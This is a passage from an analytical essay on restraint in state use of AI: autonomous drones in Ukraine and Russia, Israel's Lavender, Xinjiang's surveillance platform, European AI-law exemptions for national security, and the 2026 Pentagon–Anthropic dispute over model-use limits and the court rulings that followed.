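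Drones that send no signals can also be harder to detect, because many detectors work by picking up radio traffic between drone and pilot. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new Molniyas might evade these detectors. Ukrainian forces had already shot some down with interceptor drones in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026).

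Export controls did not keep the computers out of Russia. Nvidia does not sell them there, but buyers can get them through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). They cost a few hundred dollars and are made for civilian robots. According to The Insider, Nvidia says it can't track each one after sale. Ukrainian intelligence found another in a Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after the West had restricted such exports. Governments have a better chance of controlling the chips for large data centres, which cost far more and are needed by the thousand.

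### How much autonomy the two armies use

Fully autonomous attacks still seem to be rare. In a Norwegian report from June, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, Valle (2026) found that pilots still flew Ukrainian drones to their targets by hand, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable for the military. Meduza reports that the two armies have used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stretch of the flight, after an operator has chosen the target.

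Russia and Ukraine are both now testing drones with greater autonomy. Ukraine says that Russia has been trying out autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, disclosed in July that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests. Swift Beat, the company of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes a drone called the Bumblebee. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, its software picks out a target and guides the drone to it, with or without a pilot.

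Published figures give a better idea of how many drones are used in Ukraine than of how autonomous they are. Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, out of roughly two million in total. The share has surely grown since, but neither army publishes it. In September 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said his forces were shooting down 55 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, also reports his claim that internal Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target to dive into. Neither figure shows how many of these weapons would choose their own targets.

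Some claims about the effect of AI are hard to use as evidence. *CIA Director* (Dubovyk, 2026) quotes John Ratcliffe, the head of the CIA, as saying that Ukraine's AI-guided drones had cut the average survival time of Russian recruits on the battlefield to between 20 and 30 minutes. Even if the figure is right, most of the effect could come from the number of drones and the skill of their pilots rather than from AI.

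### What drove each army

Ukraine and Russia each have good reason to expect the other to automate. A state that held back alone would get the 0 in the earlier payoff table, and this would hurt Ukraine more than Russia because Ukraine has the smaller army and is defending its own territory. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, weighs ethics against national survival.

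Russia's autonomous drones are only part of the pressure on Ukraine to build its own. Even if Russia gave them up, Ukraine would still benefit from having them for as long as Russia kept jamming drone signals. The situation is therefore closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma than to a Stag Hunt, because automating helps each side whether or not the other does it.

Fear of retaliation can restrain enemies even in wartime. Britain and Germany both had poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it against the other's forces, partly because each expected the other to respond in kind. This deterrence worked because a gas attack is obvious and each side was holding a terrible weapon in reserve. Ukraine and Russia would each struggle to tell whether the other had switched off a piece of software, and each is already attacking with most of what it has.

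People in the industry say the process can't be reversed. Maksym Savanevskyi, of the Ukrainian drone technology company The Fourth Law, told LB.ua that it was already impossible to stop, though he has an interest in saying so. Fedorov, whom Zelensky dismissed in July, has gone into the same business, and such companies will still need customers when the war ends. *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) describes his venture, which would replace people on the battlefield with machines.

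Little of this applies to Gaza. Hamas had no targeting software for Israel to match, and it could not have punished Israel for checking each name more slowly. Israel may have developed its programs partly with stronger enemies in mind, such as Iran and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. That could explain why the army had Lavender, but not why officers gave its results so little attention. Their lack of attention had more to do with a decision to bomb many more people than analysts could research.

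A mutual limit on autonomy could in principle help Ukraine and Russia, if each could verify that the other was complying. Israel had no rival to bargain with in this way in Gaza, so restraint there depended on the army's own rules, the law, pressure from allies and suppliers, and the consciences of its officers. The army loosened some of its rules after 7 October, including the limit on how many civilian deaths an officer could risk in a strike. The IDF says its directives still required analysts to examine each target independently, but the six officers say the army stopped insisting on this early in the war.

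Outsiders also learned about the two cases in different ways. Lavender ran on military computers, and the public knows how officers used it only because some of them spoke about it. Autonomous drones fall on enemy territory, where the other side can take them apart. In July, Russia's drones carried unencrypted computers. If Russia encrypts the next ones, Ukrainian investigators will still see that the antenna is missing, but they may no longer be able to tell what the software was designed to detect.

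## Surveillance at home: Xinjiang and the exemptions in Western law

Ukraine and Russia each build autonomous drones partly because the other does. Governments seldom have that reason to watch their own people. If Chinese police scan every face in a city, Germany is no less safe, and Germany loses nothing by not surveilling its own citizens. Rivalry matters mainly for the narrower task of catching foreign spies and terrorists. States mostly watch their own populations or people they control, such as the Palestinians whose calls Israel stored.

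Governments also have less reason to restrain surveillance at home because they face no rival there, and foreign governments are unlikely to retaliate over the surveillance of another country's citizens. Self-interest doesn't restrain them much either, since a government that fears its opponents gains by watching them. Restraint therefore depends mostly on domestic law, and on whether anyone can find out what the police are doing.

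### How the Xinjiang platform works

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to about 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Riots there in 2009 killed nearly 200 people, most of them from China's Han majority. Starting in 2013, Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities. In 2017 the government began detaining large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps that it calls vocational training centres.

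The police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide whom to investigate. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a Berlin security company reverse-engineered the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform. The researchers had no password, so they could not see live data or examine the central system. But the forms and menus in the app's code showed what officials had to ask and which answers counted as suspicious.

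Officials enter details such as a person's height, blood type, bank account and religious status. The platform adds data from street cameras, parcel deliveries, electricity meters and petrol stations, where drivers must swipe an identity card. Gates at some checkpoints secretly read the identifying numbers of people's phones. The system links all of this to each resident's national identity number.

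The code lists 36 types of people for special attention, including those who have returned from abroad, had more children than the law allowed, collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", or seldom use their front door. It also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Some people come under suspicion only because of a relative, for example one who has opened a new phone account. Human Rights Watch concluded that many, if not most, of these behaviours had no clear connection with terrorism.

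When a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, the platform sends the meter readings to a local official's phone. The official investigates, chooses from a menu of reasons that includes new appliances, building work and "no explanation", and decides whether the police should look further. At a checkpoint, officers may receive instructions through the app to collect information about a person, hold him for questioning or arrest him immediately. One woman said the police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone and soon afterwards took him to a camp.

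A leaked police bulletin, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), records that the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to camps for "education and training". They placed 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not for the moment detain another 5,508. Only 706 went into criminal detention, about one for every 22 sent to the camps.

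Experts disagree about how much of this is artificial intelligence. ICIJ, the network of investigative journalists that obtained the bulletin, quotes James Mulvenon, a specialist in Chinese documents, who thinks the platform substitutes AI for human judgement. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to follow simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. The bulletin fits the Human Rights Watch description better, because it expected officials to visit people and check each name, and criticised them for doing it badly.

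People did take part in these decisions, but this protected hardly anyone. Requiring a human decision is a safeguard only if that person is free to say no. The app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, and the authorities have detained officials they thought disloyal. An official therefore took a risk by clearing a suspect, but not by sending an innocent person to a camp.

### The UN assessment and China's reply

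The UN human rights office (OHCHR) began asking for access to Xinjiang in 2018 and sent China a list of questions in March 2021, but received no formal response to them. Its assessment (OHCHR 2022) relied on Chinese laws, statistics and court decisions, satellite images, leaked papers and 40 interviews. Twenty-six interviewees said they had been detained or had worked in facilities in the region. China let the UN's human rights chief visit in May 2022, about four and a half years after the allegations began to reach her office.

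The office concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity" (quoted in CSW's *UN alleges China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang*, 2022). It was more careful about surveillance, saying that broad police powers give a legal basis to "what has been alleged to be" a large and sophisticated system (quoted in ASIS's *UN Investigation Finds Human Rights Violations*).

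China's mission to the UN rejected all the accusations in a long rebuttal that the office published alongside the assessment, according to South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*. In 2019 the Chinese embassy in London had called the leaked papers "pure fabrication and fake news". It said the centres existed to prevent terrorism, trainees' personal freedom was fully guaranteed, and there had been no terrorist incidents in Xinjiang for three years.

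Even if the claim about terrorism is true, it doesn't show that detaining people for using WhatsApp had anything to do with it. The charge of fabrication is hard to believe. The bulletin lists problems with phones registered under false names and people using the wrong identity cards, and the app, which Human Rights Watch obtained separately, has forms for investigating both. The UN office also judged several sets of leaked papers highly likely to be genuine, though it did not base any finding on them alone.

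Chinese law did little to restrain the police. Human Rights Watch thinks many of the practices broke it, whereas the UN human rights office (OHCHR) stresses how much the law allows. The difference hardly matters to a detainee, because no independent court could rule on whether the practices were legal. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty protecting privacy. OHCHR says that signing still obliges China not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

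Outsiders know much less about how the platform works today. The UN's *China responsible for serious human rights violations in Xinjiang province* reports the office's view that even if China has closed or shrunk the camps, the laws behind them remain, and that imprisonment has increased. In 2025 several Chinese police forces announced that they were using language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for work such as searching records. National rules on facial recognition took effect that June. They require companies to offer people another way to prove who they are, and they allow facial recognition cameras in public places only when necessary for public security. Since the police largely decide what public security requires, the rules restrain shops and landlords much more than the police.

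### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

Police tend to buy surveillance equipment where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and fewer cameras could make it look as if cameras cause protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem in a study that combines about three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020.

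They first confirmed that unrest leads to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. To test whether facial recognition in turn reduces unrest, they used the weather, which affects how likely protests are but is outside police control. If facial recognition works, weather that favours protest should produce less additional unrest where the police have already bought more of the technology.

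A one-standard-deviation increase in police facial recognition cut the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have brought ten extra incidents would bring seven or eight. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect of weather fell by about half. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

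The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a margin of error in the basic test that runs from almost nothing to about half. Only a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, though the results were similar for each kind. The police also chose where to buy the technology, and they may have tightened control in those places in other ways that the data do not record. The study is good evidence that facial recognition helps the police to some extent, but it is not good evidence that the technology keeps the Chinese government in power, and the economists do not claim that it does.

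They also found that firms that won a police contract after a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent, many of them for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. International competition could therefore encourage surveillance after all, because a government that refuses to watch its citizens may lose one way of helping its AI industry, though facial recognition is only one part of that industry.

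### Who buys the technology abroad

The same economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, then studied exports in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025). They collected 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 from company announcements and news reports. Chinese firms made 250 of them and American firms 215.

To account for some countries buying more advanced technology in general, the economists compared surveillance AI with goods such as robots and genomic products. By this measure, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such pattern. But mature democracies still bought more surveillance AI in total, averaging 18 deals each, compared with fewer than nine for the other countries.

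Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a purchase that year rose by about 7 percentage points, or by up to 10 once the economists allowed for other trends. Mature democracies did not show this pattern, and neither did purchases from the United States. Governments facing protests also bought more Chinese arms, so the cameras seem to have been part of a wider effort to keep control.

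It is less clear that the technology keeps autocrats in office. Among 21 countries that bought a lot of it from China during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought little. These samples are small, and a ruler determined to stay in power would buy cameras and also resist elections. American firms have not reliably refused such customers. Only three of the 23 American firms in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had published policies against some of these sales.

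### What the two European texts leave out

Democracies have written the most detailed rules on AI, but they exempted much of their own security work. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Countries that join must ensure that public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and must give people a way to complain.

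Article 3 makes exceptions for national security, national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. A country need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that they will still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. National defence falls outside the treaty, with no such condition. "Related to" is broad, and the treaty does not define national security, so each government can decide how much to exempt.

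The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union all signed the treaty on the first day. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after the signing, no signatory had ratified it.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has stronger rules and a narrower exemption. It bans some practices outright, such as using only a personality profile to predict that someone will commit a crime. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. They normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first.

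None of this applies to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on a system's purpose, not on who runs it, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service. It removes the bans as well as the procedural requirements. Suppose a city's police use a face-matching program to look for robbers. The Act applies, even if the police share the program with the intelligence service. But if the service runs its own copy only to look for foreign agents, the Act does not require a judge's approval, an assessment of the effect on people's rights, or an entry in a register.

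Since 2017, for example, French intelligence services have run programs that scan records of phone and internet connections, though not the content of messages, for patterns that might reveal a terrorist. The programs examine the records of large numbers of people whom nobody suspects. In 2024 parliament allowed the services to use the same method against foreign interference, for a trial period. The detection rules are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether every program is advanced enough to count as AI under the Act, but the exemption covers any that is.

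### The case for the exemptions

Governments have a reasonable argument about secrecy. The AI Act relies heavily on documentation, registration and telling people when a system affects them. A spy who learned which patterns the French programs look for would avoid those patterns. Officials add that intelligence services already answer to special laws and oversight bodies, whose members are cleared to see what a market regulator could not.

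The exemptions can also be defended on legal grounds. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security solely to each member country, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from its work. The drafters could not have ignored these limits. A wide exemption also made it easier for countries such as the United States and Israel to sign, though signatures without ratification have achieved little so far.

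Critics reply that the need for secrecy justifies confidential supervision, but not an exemption from the rules. A judge can approve a surveillance program in secret, as judges already do with wiretaps. Critics also worry that governments will interpret "national security" to include ordinary politics. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. The Hungarian government said the law was meant to protect children, so the national security exemption did not apply, but a government with the same aim could try to use the exemption by calling a march a national security threat.

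The critics are right about secrecy, but the legal argument for exempting national security is harder to answer, because EU countries would have to change their founding treaty to give the EU real power over their intelligence services. The Council of Europe's statute, however, excludes only defence, so its members could have included national security in the AI treaty and chose not to. Each country could still pass its own rules on security uses of AI. Restraint would then depend on domestic law, as it does in the United States, where the Pentagon and Anthropic have fought over the use of AI models for domestic surveillance.

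### What still binds

Older human rights treaties have no such gap. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, including by intelligence services. As Human Rights Watch summarises the resulting test, surveillance must have a clear basis in public law, be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, and be subject to independent authorisation and oversight. Enforcement is weak, however. A UN committee can hear individuals' complaints only against states that have accepted this procedure, and the United States, Britain and China have not.

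A court enforces the European Convention on Human Rights. Under Article 8, a government may limit privacy for national security, but only by law and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. The government must therefore justify its surveillance to a judge, which the AI Act's exemption does not require.

| Treaty or law | National security | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | Countries may leave it out | National bodies; it has no court of its own |
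| EU AI Act | Leaves out systems used only for this | Regulators and courts, for uses it covers |
| International Covenant | Covered | A UN committee, if the state allows complaints |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Covered, with limits on privacy where necessary | European Court of Human Rights |

Secret surveillance is hard to challenge because the people affected rarely know about it. Since 1978 the European Court of Human Rights has partly solved this by letting people challenge some surveillance laws without proving that anyone watched them. In 2021 it ruled that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated Article 8, partly because no independent body had to approve it in advance, but it did not forbid mass interception. The case began only after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about the programme in 2013, and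 it took eight years to reach a final judgment.

Courts have also limited the French programs. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that a country could scan everyone's connection records only while it faced a serious threat to national security, and only under review by a court or an independent body with binding powers. At the time, France's oversight commission could only advise the prime minister. The programs continue, but under a 2021 law the prime minister needs a ruling from France's highest administrative court before proceeding against the commission's advice.

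National courts can go further. In 2023 Germany's constitutional court struck down a Hamburg law on police software that searches and connects large collections of personal data, and ordered the state of Hesse to rewrite a similar one. The judges accepted that such software could help prevent serious crimes, but objected that the laws let police use it too freely and that its searches could include people who had done nothing to attract suspicion.

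These rulings worked because the governments obeyed them. In 2019 Moscow police used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had ridden the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. A court fined him for not giving notice of his one-man demonstration. The European court ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression. By then Russia was no longer a party to the convention, and its parliament had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments.

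## The Pentagon and Anthropic: can law and suppliers restrain a government?

European courts have limited surveillance, at least in countries whose governments obey them. In the United States, a supplier tried to add its own limits. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a risk to national security. The dispute arose partly because American rules leave room for both uses.

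### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The version in force when the dispute began dates from January 2023. Besides requiring appropriate human judgement, it makes the armed services test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development starts, and three must approve them again before troops receive them.

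The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require anyone to approve each target. A commander can exercise her judgement before launch, as the commander in the earlier example did when she sent twenty drones to hunt for artillery. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Software that only proposes targets falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon.

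The directive is also an internal policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress, though a 2023 law requires the secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was therefore stricter than the Pentagon's own rule, and the Pentagon could not change the ban alone.

### Watching Americans with data anyone can buy

No American statute bans "mass surveillance" by name. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires an agency to get a court order before wiretapping someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police normally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company.

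Agencies can often buy similar records instead, because data brokers collect people's locations from phone apps and sell them. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress it did not think the 2018 ruling applied to data it bought. The National Security Agency, also part of the Pentagon, later confirmed that it bought some records of Americans' internet use. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop agencies buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not pass it.

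AI makes this gap more important. Suppose an agency buys location records for 10 million phones, and an analyst needs an hour to work out where one phone's owner lives, works and worships. Analyzing all the records would take 5,000 analysts about a year. If a model could do the work for ten cents a phone, the total would be $1 million. The law didn't need to forbid this analysis when nobody could afford it. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), which ruled on one of the company's two lawsuits.

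### From contract talks to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the two uses throughout, though by January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, an objection more to the present technology than to such warfare itself.

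Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was keeping to these limits, because it could not see how officers used Claude on the Pentagon's own systems. It also had no technical means of enforcing the contract there. If an officer had used Claude to search millions of Americans' location records, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the contract set limits without providing for inspections.

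On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". An incident that month had made his officials more suspicious of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that this raised the question of whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. But an officer who depends on a program during a raid has some reason to worry if its supplier questions how it is used.

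Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second that it was too important to do without. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

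At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and promised a move to "a better and more patriotic service". Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a broad ban.

On 3 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei, apparently with a new draft of the contract, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." His memo justifying the determination, written two days earlier, had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security.

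### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Lin, a federal judge in California, heard the case about the older law, Section 3252. She suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, could review Hegseth's use of the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion during its review, citing "an active military conflict". The court upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one.

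| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also "manipulating" a product, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Could notice come afterwards? | No, because nothing was urgent | Yes |

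Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude that prevent some tasks. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse a task has manipulated the product to deny a function, even if its reasons are good. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion under the narrower definition in Section 3252.

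Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so Congress must have meant something similarly deceptive, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares her worry that any contractor with firm terms could now count as a security threat.

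The majority's argument from the text is reasonable, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "adversary" in the earlier law. But the majority's reading barely limits the defence secretary. AI companies generally train their models to refuse some requests, so he could exclude almost any of them on this ground. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't fully see.

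The judges also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to the Pentagon. Lin found that the company cannot reach, change or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The majority answered that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Lin's findings make a shutdown during an operation very unlikely. A later version could realistically refuse more requests, though testing should catch much of the change.

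The two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from nearly the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's point that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and still received the 2025 contract. The Pentagon acted only when the talks failed. Lin replied, in effect, that the restrictions had also been in place for years, and that no official had called the company untrustworthy until the dispute became public. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

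The memo supports Lin, because an official worried only about a contract term had no need to mention the press, but Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, because it offered Anthropic a way to avoid the label by signing. Both motives were probably present, so the burden of proof mattered. Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same without the public criticism, while the majority required Anthropic to show that its speech had caused the exclusion.

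On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that they would agree to rehear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

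Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not change the Pentagon's powers over weapons and surveillance. The two courts ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that says no, and neither had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse Americans' data in bulk or to choose targets. Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to buy from someone else.

### What other companies agreed to

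Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified work a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

OpenAI published parts of its contract, which lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the contract cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. That directive lets software choose targets after launch, so the clause forbids little that the Pentagon had not already forbidden itself. Citing the 2023 version has some value because a later secretary could not loosen the contract just by rewriting the directive.

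After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentionally using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. The ban goes beyond existing law and comes close to one of the limits for which the Pentagon had just excluded Anthropic. Because it covers only intentional surveillance, an agency could say that it was looking for foreigners and found Americans' records by accident. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo, though OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's business with the Pentagon.

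Google's classified contract reportedly states that its AI is not meant for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But the contract reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, so the statement is more a description of intentions than a limit.

The government has since limited what suppliers can do about a breach. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first. Microsoft could cut off some services when it found that an Israeli intelligence unit had broken its terms, but an American company would apparently need the Pentagon's permission to do the same to American forces.

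### Who should decide

Voters can remove a president but not the directors of an AI company. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on this principle when it wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds the practical concern that armed forces cannot base plans on an essential supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, wrote the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit.

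Other companies might set limits that supporters of Anthropic's two limits would oppose. A supplier with large sales in China, for example, could refuse to let American forces use its model to defend Taiwan, and it could call that refusal a matter of conscience too.

The opposing argument is that "lawful" restrains a government only weakly when the government interprets the law itself. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a law that let it demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Its lawyers argued that all the records were relevant because some might be, and a court that met in secret agreed. In March 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the agency did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the programme three months later.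 In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never allowed it, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

A Pentagon officer in those years could have signed an "all lawful uses" contract and used the supplier's software on those phone records in good faith. It took nine years and a leak before a public court ruled the programme illegal. A contract that specifically banned this use would at least have given the company grounds to object without waiting for a court, if it found out about it.

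The Pentagon says it does not want to do what Anthropic tried to forbid. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, according to WFMD, a radio station in Maryland. He also said it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, accepting Anthropic's two limits would have restricted it little. But the Pentagon objected to any company having a veto, whatever the subject, so its refusal is not good evidence that it was planning such surveillance. Parnell's statement is not binding, though, and he did not say whether analysing bought data counts as mass surveillance.

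The two principles conflict less than the dispute suggests. If a company refuses a government's terms, the government can keep control of its defence policy by choosing another supplier, and the company loses the sale but keeps its principles. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to a competitor. The Pentagon's best reply is that other contractors had built Claude into their own products, so ending its own contract would not have removed it. That justifies telling those contractors to stop using Claude in military systems, but not forbidding them to do any business with Anthropic.

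Congress could settle the underlying question better than the Pentagon or Anthropic, because its members are elected and a statute on bought data or autonomous weapons would bind every supplier and every later defence secretary until Congress repealed it. The House came fairly close on bought data in 2024. Until Congress closes the gaps in the law, companies and officials will keep negotiating over them in contracts that the public mostly can't read.

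### What one supplier's refusal can achieve

Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to its chief technology officer, whom Constantin cites. A refusal works only if every capable supplier joins in. Suppose there are five, and each independently has an even chance of refusing some use. The chance that all five refuse is 1 in 32. If punishing one company lowers each supplier's chance to one in four, the chance of a joint refusal falls to about 1 in 1,000. In reality their decisions are linked, because employees may press their own company to follow another's example. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

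The refusal achieved more by making the issue public. Without it, few Americans would have known that the Pentagon wanted to remove the limits, and OpenAI would have been under less pressure to add its clause on domestic surveillance. But this depended on a company being willing to take a large risk. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It had an interest in estimating high, but over a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. A company with less money or fewer other customers might well have signed.

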